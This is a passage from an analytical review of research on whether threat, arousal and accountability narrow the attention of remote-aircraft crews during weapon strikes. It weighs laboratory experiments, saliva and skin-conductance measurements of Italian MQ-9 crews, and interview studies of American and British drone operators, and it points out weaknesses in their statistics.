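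*Acting upon threat* reports a similar experiment in which people's gaze moved towards the centre when they could avoid the shock, whether they expected it to be strong or weak. Being able to act on a threat may therefore matter more than how bad the threat is. This fits a little awkwardly with appraisal theory, which suggests that people should feel more threatened when they can do nothing. But people who must react quickly can't be sure of succeeding, so they may still feel threatened.

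Neither gaze result shows that anyone missed a cue, because people can notice things without looking straight at them. Merscher and colleagues also found that the threat slowed people's hearts while their skin conductance rose and their pupils widened, so a slow pulse in a ground station would not prove that an operator was calm.

Stanković and colleagues tested narrowing and distractibility together. Thirty-one students watched clips from a film about a shark attack on one day and from a documentary about the Great Wall of China on another. After each clip, they searched a ring of eight shapes for two odd ones out and judged whether the lines inside them matched. The ring was either small and near the centre of vision or larger and further out, and half the displays included a distracting red shape.

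The shark film raised anxiety by about 15 points on a scale from 20 to 80, while the documentary lowered it by about 2. Accuracy was almost identical, at 88.4 per cent after the shark film and 88.6 per cent after the documentary, and speed did not differ reliably. Anxiety did not increase the students' distraction by the red shape or their advantage at the centre. Stanković and colleagues suggest that the demanding task led the students to compensate for their anxiety.

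A simpler possibility is that the fear wore off. The students filled in the anxiety questionnaire straight after a clip, but then did more than 400 trials, which must have taken around twenty minutes. The centre and the edge also never competed, because each display had only one ring, so the outer ring was the main task whenever it appeared. The experiment is evidence that anxiety doesn't shrink the visual field, but it can't show whether anxious people give up a secondary task to protect a main one.

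Cass, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of stress on perceptual learning in a virtual reality environment*, used a task closer to shooting. On each trial a participant saw up to eight striped patches, judged which way they tilted on average, and shot one of two identical soldiers accordingly. One group received shocks at random, another after every tenth mistake, and a third received none. If threat reduces the number of cues people use, shocks should impair judgments most when there are many patches to average.

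Both shock groups reported more anxiety than the group without shocks, but their accuracy was not reliably different, and extra patches did not reduce it any more than in the other group. With only seventeen people across the three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Easterbrook's hypothesis also predicts that people lose secondary cues first, and the patches were all part of the main task. However, accuracy did fall when a bar on the screen showed that the player's virtual "health" was low, with or without shocks. Cass and colleagues attribute this to engagement or motivation, though fear of failing may also have contributed.

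In a more relevant study, *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, people had to spot aggressive acts while a bystander's face was also visible. Participants were more likely to call an act aggressive when the bystander looked afraid. The threat of shock did not change how well they spotted aggression or how much the bystander's expression, a secondary cue, influenced them.

Reviews of acute stress also report mixed effects. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, a study of military parachute jumping, summarises a 2016 meta-analysis in which Shields and colleagues found that stress impaired working memory and mental flexibility but might improve selective attention, the ability to ignore what is irrelevant. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* cites improvements on attention tasks, but also a study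 in which highly stressed people scanned their workplace less and missed hazards.

Narrowed attention can improve scores on a Stroop test, because the word's meaning is only a distraction and people do better if they miss it. Improved selective attention on this test is therefore not necessarily evidence against narrowing. To distinguish good concentration from missing useful cues, researchers need a test in which the secondary information is useful.

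Stress may also make people slower to shift their attention. Li, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety*, recorded brain activity after putting people under social stress, and found a lasting shift of attention towards the left side of the visual field. They interpret this as a loss of flexibility in moving attention between competing things. An operator with this problem might be slow to leave the target for a warning, or to return to it after a distraction, though this inference goes well beyond the brain recordings.

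Anxiety could also affect what people learn about a scene. Neuroscience News' *Temporary Anxiety Impairs Threat Recognition and Learning* describes an experiment by Marino and colleagues in which seventy people picked flowers in a virtual landscape. Flowers in one zone predicted an electric shock, and those in another were safe. According to the headline, temporary anxiety was associated with poorer learning about the threat. An operator who hasn't learned which part of a scene is dangerous may watch the wrong part, however wide their attention is.

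The evidence for distractibility is strongest when the distraction is conspicuous and irrelevant, such as a red shape that is never the target. The best evidence for narrowing comes from older experiments that gave people a demanding main task and a secondary task that also mattered. Both effects could be real. But the case that imagined danger narrows attention still depends heavily on Weltman's experiment with fifteen men in a chamber, and newer experiments with threats and frightening films have mostly not given people two competing tasks. A larger version of Weltman's experiment, with the control group inside the chamber and both an easy and a hard central task, would be a much better test than another visual search experiment with a red distractor.

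## How stressed remote aircraft crews are when they use weapons

The laboratory results apply to ground-station crews only if those crews become aroused too. Researchers have taken saliva and skin readings from one group of crews during flights and asked other crews what they remember of their strikes. Only the interviews cover killing, but memories are easier to exaggerate than the readings.

### Twelve men on a two-hour flight

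In *Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission*, Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018) followed six experienced pilots and six experienced sensor operators of the Italian Air Force through a daytime MQ-9 flight. The researchers collected saliva before the flight, every half-hour during it, and 15 and 30 minutes afterwards. They tested it for amylase, an enzyme that increases within minutes when stress activates the nerves of the salivary glands. An armband recorded skin conductance during the same period, which rises as people sweat. The men also filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after the flight.

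Their average anxiety score rose from 27.3 to 31.7 on a scale from 20 to 80. The increase was statistically reliable but small, and it left them near the calm end of the scale. When Stanković and colleagues showed students a shark film, it raised the students' scores by more than three times as much on a scale with the same range.

The bodily measures are harder to interpret. In one analysis, skin conductance was above its starting level from an hour into the flight until half an hour after it ended. In a second analysis, which separated pilots from sensor operators, it did not change reliably over time. The first analysis also appears to contain an error. Valenzano and colleagues report 10 and 60 degrees of freedom, the numbers that determine how large an effect must be to count as more than chance, but twelve people measured seven times should give 6 and 66.

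Amylase changed reliably in both analyses. It fell early in the flight and peaked 15 minutes after the end, which is not what one would expect if the men were under stress throughout. Only two of the six later samples differed reliably from the first, and one of those differences, at 30 minutes, was apparently the early fall. Valenzano and colleagues think the men were tense before take-off, relaxed once the aircraft was up, and became tense again around the landing. This is plausible, but no comparison group spent the same morning at a desk, so the time of day or something else unconnected with flying could explain some of the pattern.

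Knowing whether pilots or sensor operators reacted more would be useful, because the sensor operator's job most resembles a laboratory test of narrowing. Valenzano and colleagues report higher values in pilots in their abstract, but higher values in sensor operators in their discussion, where they also suggest reasons for the difference. The statistics don't settle it, because neither measure changed over time in a reliably different way in the two groups.

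They also report that the men whose bodies reacted more became more anxious, and give correlations of 0.21 for skin conductance and 0.29 for amylase. They call both significant. With $n$ people, a correlation is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it is larger than

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t for $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For twelve people, $t$ is 2.228, and the threshold is $2.228/\sqrt{4.964 + 10}$, or about 0.58. The larger of the two correlations is only half of that. Correlations of this size would reach the reported levels of significance in a sample of roughly 80 to 90 people. Twelve men giving seven saliva samples each makes 84 samples, so the researchers may have counted samples instead of people, although the paper doesn't explain how they did the calculation. Either way, the data are too weak to link the men's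 bodily reactions to their anxiety.

Valenzano and colleagues report no weapon strike and did not measure attention, which is the study's biggest limitation for this question. If their explanation is right, the flight was most stressful when the crew could have crashed an aircraft. A crash would not have hurt anyone in the ground station, so the study is modest evidence that arousal can change without personal danger. It does not show how much arousal changes when the crew is about to kill someone.

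### Nerves before the shot

Campo interviewed 113 American crew members in thirteen squadrons about killing, and left out two who were sure that their weapons had killed nobody. The remaining 111, 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, made up about 4.3 per cent of all MQ-1 and MQ-9 aircrew. The interviews lasted fifty minutes on average. Campo took notes by hand because nearly all the squadrons restricted electronic devices.

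He asked whether they had experienced "pre-strike jitters", such as a raised heart rate, sweating, shaking, or feeling extremely hot or cold. Only three of the 111 said they had none at their first strike. One person's hand shook so badly that it was hard to press the buttons, and another could hardly speak and needed a minute to recover before the crew could shoot. Someone who had fired perhaps a thousand practice shots was surprised to be shaking before the real one.

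Of all the evidence on remote crews, these answers come closest to showing arousal during weapon use, because Campo asked about the minutes before and during an attack. But it is easy to read too much into them. Crew members needed to report only one symptom to be counted, so a slightly faster pulse counted the same as uncontrollable shaking. Campo also named the symptoms in his question, which may have prompted people to remember them. Almost anyone would be nervous the first time, and although some crew members told him that the adrenaline or the shaking came back every time, he did not ask everybody about every strike.

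Crew members also had reasons to overstate or understate their nerves. Many disliked hearing their job compared to a video game, and admitting to nerves helps rebut that comparison. Others might have feared being taken off flying duties if they admitted to too much distress, even though Campo kept the interviews anonymous. He also had little access to people who had already left flying after a severe reaction. But 108 of the 111 reported jitters, so even if half of those had imagined or exaggerated them, about half of the whole group would still have been aroused at their first strike.

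British crews gave Lee similar descriptions. Between July 2016 and February 2018 he carried out 90 interviews in the RAF Reaper community, including some with crew members' spouses and partners, and spent time with both Reaper squadrons. Almost all the crew members described a rapid heart rate and a spike of adrenaline before and during a strike, although for some the reaction weakened over time.

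Lee also watched one strike from directly behind the sensor operator, who was guiding a Hellfire missile towards an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute that the missile was in the air, and when it hit he exclaimed, "My heart's beating out of my chest!" This is better evidence than a memory from years before, because the operator was describing what he felt at the time. Still, nobody measured his heart rate, and having a visiting researcher behind him may have added to the tension.

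The reaction seems to start well before the missile leaves the aircraft. Lee reports that crews may fire only once for every five or six times they start seeking authorisation or get a call about a possible strike, but that starting the process is enough to cause a spike in most of them. One of Campo's interviewees said that gathering intelligence could feel like a video game, but that a "mental switch" happened instantly when the crew turned to a strike. If attention narrows with arousal, it could begin to narrow while the crew is still deciding whether to fire and could still act on a warning.

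A few people described the opposite. One very experienced British crew member told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target and that his heart rate barely moved. He may have been calm, but the shock experiment by Merscher and colleagues showed that a steady pulse doesn't prove it. An armband like the one the Italian crews wore would be a better check because it records skin conductance.

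Lee expects the crews of fast jets such as the Typhoon to react in the same way when they use weapons. If he is right, being in the aircraft adds little to the arousal crews experience during a strike. His expectation is untested, because he interviewed Reaper crews and did not measure either group. A test would need to measure both groups with the same instruments, ideally during strikes on the same kind of target.

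### Which strikes bring the strongest reactions

Nearly everyone was nervous, but the cause could have been the killing itself, the chance of missing, the soldiers who needed help or the people watching. Campo came closer to separating these causes when he compared emotional reactions to first strikes with reactions to three other kinds of strike: those supporting friendly troops in danger, those that caused or nearly caused unintended damage, and those that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties.

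The table gives the share of people who reported any emotional reaction and the share who reported a negative one, such as sadness, anger or shock. The last column divides each negative rate by the negative rate for first strikes.

| Event, from Campo's interviews | Any reaction | Negative reaction | Negative rate compared with first strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 71.6% | 27.9% | 1.0 |
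| Friendly troops in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 1.9 |
| Actual or near collateral damage | 77.8% | 66.7% | 2.4 |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% | 2.6 |

Danger to friendly troops ranks highest in the first column. Campo emphasises this finding and takes it as a sign that crews form a mental connection with troops thousands of kilometres away. However, the differences in that column were not statistically significant, and the groups were small. He withholds their sizes for operational reasons, but his percentages would fit groups of only 19, 9 and 11 people. If two people in a group of 19 had answered differently, the figure for friendly troops would have fallen to 79 per cent, below the figure for unintended casualties and barely above the one for collateral damage.

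The order changes in the second column, which fits the idea of threat better. Danger to friendly troops still brought more negative reactions than a first strike did, but fewer than the two kinds of accident. Many reactions to helping troops were happy. One sensor operator felt bad after his first strike but joyful after a later one that supported soldiers under fire. People who report only joy at saving others may also have feared for them beforehand, but their reports aren't evidence of that fear.

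Campo also writes that crews who struck in support of troops in danger were 3.0 times more likely to react negatively than at a first strike. That number is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table shows that the rate of negative reactions was less than twice as high. His odds ratio for unintended damage, 4.1, doesn't match his percentages, which give about 5.2. These problems don't change the direction of the results, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

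Another set of interviews, with 74 US Air Force Predator and Reaper crew members, found an increased risk of negative reactions in only two situations. Crew members who had witnessed civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to react negatively, and those who had witnessed damage to property were 1.94 times as likely. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from just above 1.1 to about 3.3.

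The 74 interviews identified only civilian casualties and property damage, but this does not contradict what Campo found about friendly troops. The mission factors in the interview study were how familiar the target was, how the mission turned out and how sharp the video was. Danger to friendly troops was not listed, so the study is not evidence for or against the idea that fear for comrades is what makes a strike stressful.

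Neither set of interviews found stronger negative reactions among people who had watched a target for a long time or had seen the strike in high definition. Everyone Campo asked denied forming a personal connection with a target. These findings are hard to reconcile with Blair and House's argument that a sharp picture and long observation create intimacy with the person on the screen. They also conflict with some of Lee's interviews. One pilot described watching a man eat, pray and play with his children for weeks, and then seeing the family's grief when his body was brought to them. Perhaps British crews watched for longer, or American crews were less willing to admit to a lieutenant colonel that they felt attached to a target.

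One of the American cases suggests that danger to troops can affect a crew even if the crew never fires. A former fighter or bomber pilot had used weapons eleven times from remotely piloted aircraft and reported no significant reaction to the first of those strikes. His strongest reaction came on a mission to help troops in contact with the enemy, during which his own aircraft used no weapons. A single case can't establish a cause, but this one fits the appraisal view better than the view that killing itself disturbs people.

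### Distress that comes later

The figures in the table are mostly about feelings after a strike. Campo asked people whether they remembered an emotional response after their first engagement and how it had changed over the following weeks and months. Those feelings may be very weak evidence of how aroused the person was while the weapon was in the air.

In his own data, 108 of the 111 people reported jitters before their first strike, but only 36 reported a negative emotion after it. At least 72 people were therefore nervous beforehand without reporting a negative emotion later. A researcher who used later distress to identify who had been aroused would miss at least two-thirds of them.

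Distress can also begin after an attack. A sensor operator under the age of 21 told Campo that he had been nervous before his first strike, but that it really hit him when the crew zoomed in on the body and his heart started pumping. That night he couldn't talk to his wife. Four days later he began thinking about a child who might grow up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help. He later returned to flying and killed someone in a second strike. He had jitters that time too, but no significant reaction afterwards.

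The image of the body can't have affected what he noticed or missed before the first strike. Crews also often learn about civilian casualties only when the smoke clears, too late to affect what they noticed beforehand. Jamie, a British mission intelligence coordinator, took part in a strike on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives, and the strike also killed several civilians. He told Lee that it was "an awful nightmare". The crew then spent hours watching people remove the bodies. Most of his horror must have come from what he saw after the missile hit.

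Near misses could be different, because a crew that sees a child run towards the target with ten seconds to go may be frightened in time for the fear to affect its attention. Campo counted near misses together with actual harm, so his figures don't separate fear during an attack from guilt or sorrow after it.

Surveys of trauma are even less direct evidence of how stressed crews are when they fire. One that Campo summarises, by Wayne Chappelle and others at the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine, found that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators reported moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The absence of such symptoms in the other 95.7 per cent doesn't show that they were calm when they fired, and many may never have fired at all. In three squadrons that Campo visited, only 50, 42 and 64 per cent of the pilots had used weapons in combat, and the survey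 also included intelligence staff, who watch strikes but don't carry them out.

Operators in the Air Force's earlier surveys also did not name combat as their main source of stress, but the researchers cautioned that some individuals might still find using weapons very stressful. People who work long shifts for years and fire a missile once or twice may well complain more about the shifts, even if the strike was their most stressful moment. Lee heard about constant tiredness in the Reaper Force very often.

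### From a racing heart to a missed cue

Even if a crew is aroused when it uses a weapon, that doesn't show that its attention narrowed. The arousal can come from hard work rather than threat. The most stressful parts of the Italian flight may have been the take-off and landing, when a crew has a lot to do. Leibowitz's study of treadmill walkers also showed that a racing heart doesn't always make people miss things in the periphery.

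A British veteran called Ken told Lee that whenever he watches television footage from a police helicopter, his heart rate starts to rise and he begins planning how to attack the person or vehicle on the screen, even though nobody he is protecting is in danger. He had enjoyed the work and missed it, and his reaction looks more like learned excitement than fear. A heart monitor might record much the same response during a strike as during one of these programmes, and the reading would not show whether he had overlooked somebody at the edge of the picture.

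The interviews contain little about attention. Campo's chapter on "cognitive" responses covers how people thought about their work after killing, such as wanting to become better aviators or to leave. Some of the longer cases are more helpful.

The most relevant account comes from a young sensor operator whose crew had to switch with little notice to helping troops under fire. The troops had already taken two casualties, and the controller on the ground, who was "extremely amped up", wanted an immediate strike so that helicopters could collect the wounded. The pilot talked to the controller while the sensor operator tracked the target, and the two hardly spoke to each other. The sensor operator told Campo that it felt like a training run, with no time to think. The controller estimated that the strike had killed ten enemy fighters, and the helicopters got the wounded out. Afterwards the sensor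 operator shook and had what he called a kind of panic attack. He hid in a dark room until he thought everyone else had left, and then had to stop the car on his way home.

Much of this resembles attentional narrowing. Both men kept up their main tasks under great strain but almost stopped talking to each other, which is one way a crew passes on doubts about the target. But it also resembles good training, since two people who have rehearsed an attack many times may not need to talk much. A pilot also can't easily hold two conversations at once. The account doesn't mention anything that either man failed to notice. Even if it did, threat, time pressure and a heavy workload arrived together, so the failure would have had at least three possible causes.

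In two other cases, some of the people under attack got away. One pilot, whose hands were shaking and who found it hard to talk, struck at two men with his crew and killed one. Another pilot, who was also nervous, killed one of three men and couldn't find the other two again. Stress may not be why the crews lost sight of the survivors, who could have run behind a wall, into trees, or out of the camera's view. If so, there was no cue for the crews to miss.

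The most dramatic symptoms, such as a hand shaking too much to press a button or a pilot being unable to speak to the controller, are closer to general impairment than to narrowed attention, because they disrupt the main task. An operator whose attention has narrowed might look composed and hold the laser steady, but never mention the woman walking up the path.

The first of those two pilots had settled in for about three hours of boredom when the order came to find and strike the two men. He told Campo that remote crews can go from being "bored-to-death" to extremely busy in five minutes, and have to be ready for that day after day. If such a crew missed a cue early in the attack, before becoming stressed, a lack of alertness might explain the miss better than stress would.

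Crews begin preparing for many more strikes than they carry out, so a better test would be to record pulse and skin conductance during every preparation and compare occasions when the same person was more and less aroused. People who had not taken part could watch the mission's video and sound recordings, without knowing how the attack ended, and list everything that was visible and relevant to the decision. Researchers could then check which of those things the crew had mentioned or acted on, although silence wouldn't prove that a crew member had missed something. If the crew tracked as steadily when more aroused but picked up fewer secondary cues, with a similar number of messages and a similar deadline, that would be much stronger evidence of narrowed attention than more interviews about feeling jittery.

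Many drone crews in Ukraine work within reach of enemy artillery and drones, so if their hearts raced and they missed things on the screen, fear for their own lives could explain it. They could still serve as a comparison group for crews doing similar work from a safe distance, if the aircraft, displays and tasks were similar enough. A pilot steering a small explosive drone through goggles has a very different job from a Reaper crew holding a laser on a target, and a difference in what they missed might come from the job instead of the danger.

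## Whether accountability and fear of judgement narrow attention

Commanders can watch a remote crew's video live, and investigators may review the recordings if a strike kills the wrong person. A crew member who is in no danger can still dread making a mistake that others will see, which would be a self-evaluation threat.

Experiments on social comparison suggest that fear of doing badly makes people concentrate on the central part of a task and neglect the rest. This seems to conflict with research on accountability, which suggests that expecting to have to justify their decisions to others can make people check more of the information in front of them.

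### Seeing a dollar sign that is not there

*The Focusing Effect of Self-Evaluation Threat in Coaction and Social Comparison* (Muller and Butera, 2007) reports five experiments on students who worked alongside someone else or learned how someone else had scored. Muller and Butera propose that a student who may be doing worse than another person keeps worrying about it, which leaves less attention for peripheral cues.

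In four of the experiments, students looked for a dollar sign in a picture full of S's, vertical bars and right angles. Each picture appeared for 70 milliseconds before a jumble of letters replaced it. Half of the pictures contained a dollar sign. The others contained only its parts, but students often reported seeing one anyway, because they had combined an S with a bar from elsewhere in the picture. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction.

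The task comes from Anne Treisman's theory of how people see objects. She argued that people detect simple features, such as a curve or a line, without attention, but need attention to tell which features belong together. They combine features correctly only when they narrow their attention enough to exclude neighbouring shapes. Someone who spreads their attention over the whole picture may know that it contained an S and a bar but not that the two were apart, so reporting fewer false dollar signs suggests narrower attention.

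Muller and Butera found no reliable difference in how often students missed real dollar signs in any of the four experiments. If students had made fewer false reports simply because they had become more reluctant to report a dollar sign, they would also have missed more of the real ones.

### The effect of a better performer

In the first experiment, the other student was the experimenters' accomplice and sat either in the same cubicle or elsewhere. During a short first round, students with company reported a dollar sign in 48 per cent of the pictures without one, compared with 57 per cent for students on their own. The experimenters then gave some students invented scores. Students who believed the other person had done better made fewer errors in the second round, even if that person was in another cubicle. When they believed the other person had done worse, the other person's presence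 made no difference.

The next three experiments varied why a student might feel inadequate. French students learn at school that a mark below the midpoint is a fail, so an invented score of 35 per cent could be threatening even without a rival.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Fewer false dollar signs | More false dollar signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | Students beside someone whose score they didn't know, or who believed the other person had done better | Students alone with no comparison, or who believed the other person had done worse |
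| 2 | 55 | Students who believed they had scored 35%, or who had company | Students alone who believed they had scored 65% |
| 3 | 54 | Students who believed they had scored 35%, or less than the other person | Students who believed they had scored 65% and beaten the other person |
| 4 | 22 | Students who believed they had scored 35% and the other person 50% | Students with the same scores who heard that 35% was really good for this task |

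The fourth experiment is especially informative because every student had the same low score and the same superior rival. The students whom the experimenter reassured made errors on 56 per cent of the relevant pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the others. This difference is large but very imprecise, because there were only 22 students. Muller and Butera's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of roughly 8 to 52 percentage points.

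Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The first-round difference in the first experiment was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that company could only reduce errors. The second experiment found a bigger first-round difference, 46 against 61 per cent, which was significant on a two-tailed test as well. Muller and Butera also never measured whether students felt threatened, but inferred it from the scores they had given them. They excluded 20 of the original 254 students for doubting the scores or being unable to recall them.

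### Narrower focus or more effort?

In these four experiments, a narrower focus also improved performance, so the students might just have been trying harder. To separate effort from narrowed attention, the fifth experiment used a task in which ignoring peripheral information could slow people down.

Forty students looked for an O among three Q's, with one letter towards each corner of the screen. Just before the letters appeared, a black dot flashed for 30 milliseconds in one of the four places. It marked the O's place half the time and a Q's place the other half. Muller and Butera treat the dot as peripheral because the students didn't need it, but it was useful. A student who checked the letters one by one would look at two letters on average to find the O if they started at the dot, and two and a half if they ignored it.

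If threat made students try harder, they should have answered faster wherever the dot appeared. If it narrowed their attention, the dot should have affected them less, and they should have answered more slowly when it marked the right place.

Students who believed they were ahead of the other person responded in 514 milliseconds when the dot was correct and 534 when it was wrong, an advantage of 20 milliseconds. Those who believed they were behind got no advantage from a correct dot, responding in 567 milliseconds when it was correct and 561 when it was wrong. They were 53 milliseconds slower than the first group when the dot was correct, which is hard to explain by extra effort.

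Every student in the main experiment received a comparison, so feeling ahead might have made people use the dot more than usual. A pilot makes this less likely, because the dot gave 11 students who worked alone an advantage of 16 milliseconds, close to that of the students who felt ahead. But the difference between the two main groups was only just significant ($p = 0.041$). The students also did 72 trials before they received any scores, and Muller and Butera don't report using those trials to check that the groups started out alike.

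In *Upward Social Comparison Generates Attentional Focusing*, Normand and Croizet (2013) also tested whether comparison with someone better narrows people's attention or makes them try harder. If people try harder, they should give their habitual response more readily. They therefore used a peripheral item that usually triggers such a response, so extra effort should have made people react to it more. But people who compared themselves with someone better paid less attention to the item, and they didn't become faster overall.

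Being outperformed narrowed attention only when Normand and Croizet presented the task as a measure of intellectual ability. The comparison had to involve something the person cared about. A sensor operator might not mind that a colleague types faster, but might feel threatened by a colleague with a better record of guiding missiles.

The effect also seems to depend on whether the other person is a rival or a partner. Lastrego, Muller and Butera gave 129 people the dollar-sign task and told them they would either compete or cooperate with someone. Competitors again focused more narrowly when the other person was a better performer, but people who were cooperating did so when the other person was a worse one. The researchers had predicted this reversal, reasoning that people identify with a partner and share in the partner's strengths and weaknesses. A nervous sensor operator might therefore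 notice more when working with an excellent pilot than with a struggling one.

If better and worse partners can both be threatening, researchers need to measure the threat instead of inferring it from who scored higher. More independent evidence would also help. The three conditions with a companion present in Muller and Butera's first experiment correspond to those in an experiment in Muller, Atzeni and Butera (2004), *Coaction and upward social comparison reduce the illusory conjunction effect*, so the two papers may not count as separate confirmations. Muller was also an examiner of Normand's doctoral thesis. A large replication in an unconnected laboratory would be more useful than another variation on the dollar-sign task.

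### Being watched

A commander watching the video is observing the crew rather than competing with them, so studies of observers are a closer comparison than studies of rivals. Muller and Butera describe an experiment by Huguet and colleagues in which the mere presence of an observer improved people's scores on the Stroop colour-naming test. Narrower attention can produce this kind of improvement.

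The person judging may not need to be present. *Social Context Effects in the Stroop Task* discusses experiments by MacKinnon and colleagues in which people worked alone while a competitor waited outside. Expecting to be compared may have been enough to draw their attention away from the meaning of the words. If so, the possibility of a later investigation could affect a crew as it prepares to fire.

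In 1976 Geen tested whether an experimenter's presence also makes people miss information that would help them. He asked people to memorise material that came with extra cues, some helpful and some harmful. People used fewer of these cues when the experimenter was present, particularly if they were anxious about tests. According to Muller and Butera, the usual advantage of helpful cues over harmful ones disappeared. Operators in a ground station might similarly miss useful information when others are present, but Geen used a memory task, and the effect depended partly on how anxious people were about tests.

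An audience doesn't seem to make people worse at seeing things at the edge of their vision. *Cognitive tunneling*, a 1983 experiment, placed the main task there, and volunteers seem to have kept up their performance on it in front of an audience. The researchers measured how quickly volunteers responded to that task, so the experiment is better evidence of how people handle their main task under pressure than of whether they lose attention to other things.

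An operator who considers warnings secondary might still miss them in the middle of the screen, where a designer would put them on the assumption that stress shrinks the visual field. A commander could change the operator's priorities with one question. If a colonel asks whether a man is carrying a rifle, the man's hands become the central cue and the doorway behind him becomes a peripheral one, even though nothing on the screen has moved.

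Normand (2012), in *Situations évaluatives menaçantes et gestion de l'attention*, describes a driving-simulator study in which Yeung and von Hippel found that women were twice as likely to hit a pedestrian if they were thinking about the stereotype that women drive badly. Normand suggests that such a driver may concentrate so hard on parking correctly that she forgets to look behind her. But collisions alone can't establish that attention narrowed, because a driver who sees the pedestrian may still brake too late.

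### How far the laboratory resembles a strike

The dollar-sign task differs greatly from a strike. The students saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and had no one to consult, while a sensor operator may watch a house for hours, zoom in and ask a colleague what something is. The students also had only one task, so Muller and Butera couldn't observe them neglecting a second task while keeping up the first. They inferred a narrower focus from the kind of mistake the students made.

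The fifth experiment comes closer, because the threatened students seem to have ignored the dot, which was a useful cue. But they were only 53 milliseconds slower, and in that time someone running at five metres a second covers about 27 centimetres. A delay that short would hardly ever change a crew's decision. The danger in a strike is that the crew won't notice the runner at all. The students couldn't miss the O in that way, because it stayed on the screen until they answered.

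An operator has far more to fear than a student with a poor score, which could strengthen the effect, but also far more practice, which could weaken it. An operator may also rely more on judgement than on eyesight. Muller and Butera mention earlier experiments in which people facing a more powerful or competitive source of influence showed more confirmation bias, and they suggest that these people were focusing exclusively on their own hypothesis. A crew afraid of looking foolish might likewise cling to its first identification of a target, even if it noticed every cue.

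### Having to explain a decision

Much of the evidence that accountability can help comes from research on automation. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a simulated flight in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events but occasionally failed to announce one. Of the six events the aid didn't announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The two groups tracked the target about equally well. The students with the aid had apparently stopped checking the gauges and map for themselves. This resembles attentional narrowing, but it happened without any threat from the experimenters.

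Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability could reduce errors of this kind. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce. They were also less likely to follow its advice when more reliable information contradicted it. Pressure to justify themselves made these students use more of the available cues rather than narrowing their attention.

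It is less clear that accountability helps professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues replaced the student task with airline-style "glass cockpits", and the experimenters' demands for accountability had no significant effect on the pilots. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often against other information and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots also already know they are answerable for their flying. Remote crews know they are answerable too, so one more officer watching the feed may not affect them much.

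Simulated combat identification is closer to a crew's work. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students searched for targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless they were accountable. Because identification was the main task, the result doesn't show whether accountable students would also have noticed something secondary, such as a bystander.

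Newer work with AI also hasn't measured what people overlook. In León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to have to justify their strategy. The researchers measured how much people shared with the agent. Wilkins comments elsewhere that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, and that the older findings may not apply there.

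### Which kinds of accountability help

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. Such thinking is most likely when the audience is also well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reach a decision, not only how it turns out.

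Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He added that accountability helps only when people respect the audience and don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Remote crews meet some of these conditions. They know in advance that others may review a strike, and military lawyers and experienced commanders have good reason to ask about it. But a crew that has called a man a fighter for three hours already has an opinion to defend, and a commander who keeps asking when the crew will be ready to fire has made his view fairly obvious. If investigators mostly examine strikes that went wrong, crews may also conclude that they will be judged by the result.

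When people know what their audience wants, it is easiest to provide it. *Do the Right Thing* used a simulated meeting in which advertising staff discussed a campaign, and found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, but not necessarily the most accurate. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts similarly distinguishes changing what analysts say they think from changing how they think.

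Investigators listening to a recording can't easily tell whether an operator missed a cue or noticed it and kept quiet. Suppose a sensor operator sees a small figure near the target but says nothing because the commander clearly wants to fire. The recording would sound much the same if he had never noticed the figure. Investigators who counted every silence as a missed cue would overestimate how much fear of judgement narrows attention, and might recommend better screens when the crew needed to feel freer to object.

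Holding crews accountable only for their process may not be the best solution either. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who had to justify their methods, answer for their results, or do both. Those who did both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and better at sharing knowledge than those who answered only for their results. A crew that knew nobody would check whether it had identified the target correctly might learn to justify poor decisions well.

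### Being ranked and being asked to explain

The two sets of findings seem to conflict, perhaps because being ranked and having to explain a decision are different kinds of pressure. Once Muller and Butera's students learned that they had done badly, they could only worry. Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for whatever a critic might bring up, such as a gauge they haven't checked or a person they haven't identified.

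The experiments also differ in that the dollar-sign task measured what people take in at a glance, while the automation studies measured what they choose to check over several minutes. An operator who expects a review could check the target more thoroughly during the long watch and then, because of the same review, take in less of the picture in the last few seconds. This way of reconciling the results is still a guess, because none of these experiments compared ranking with a demand for explanation on the same task.

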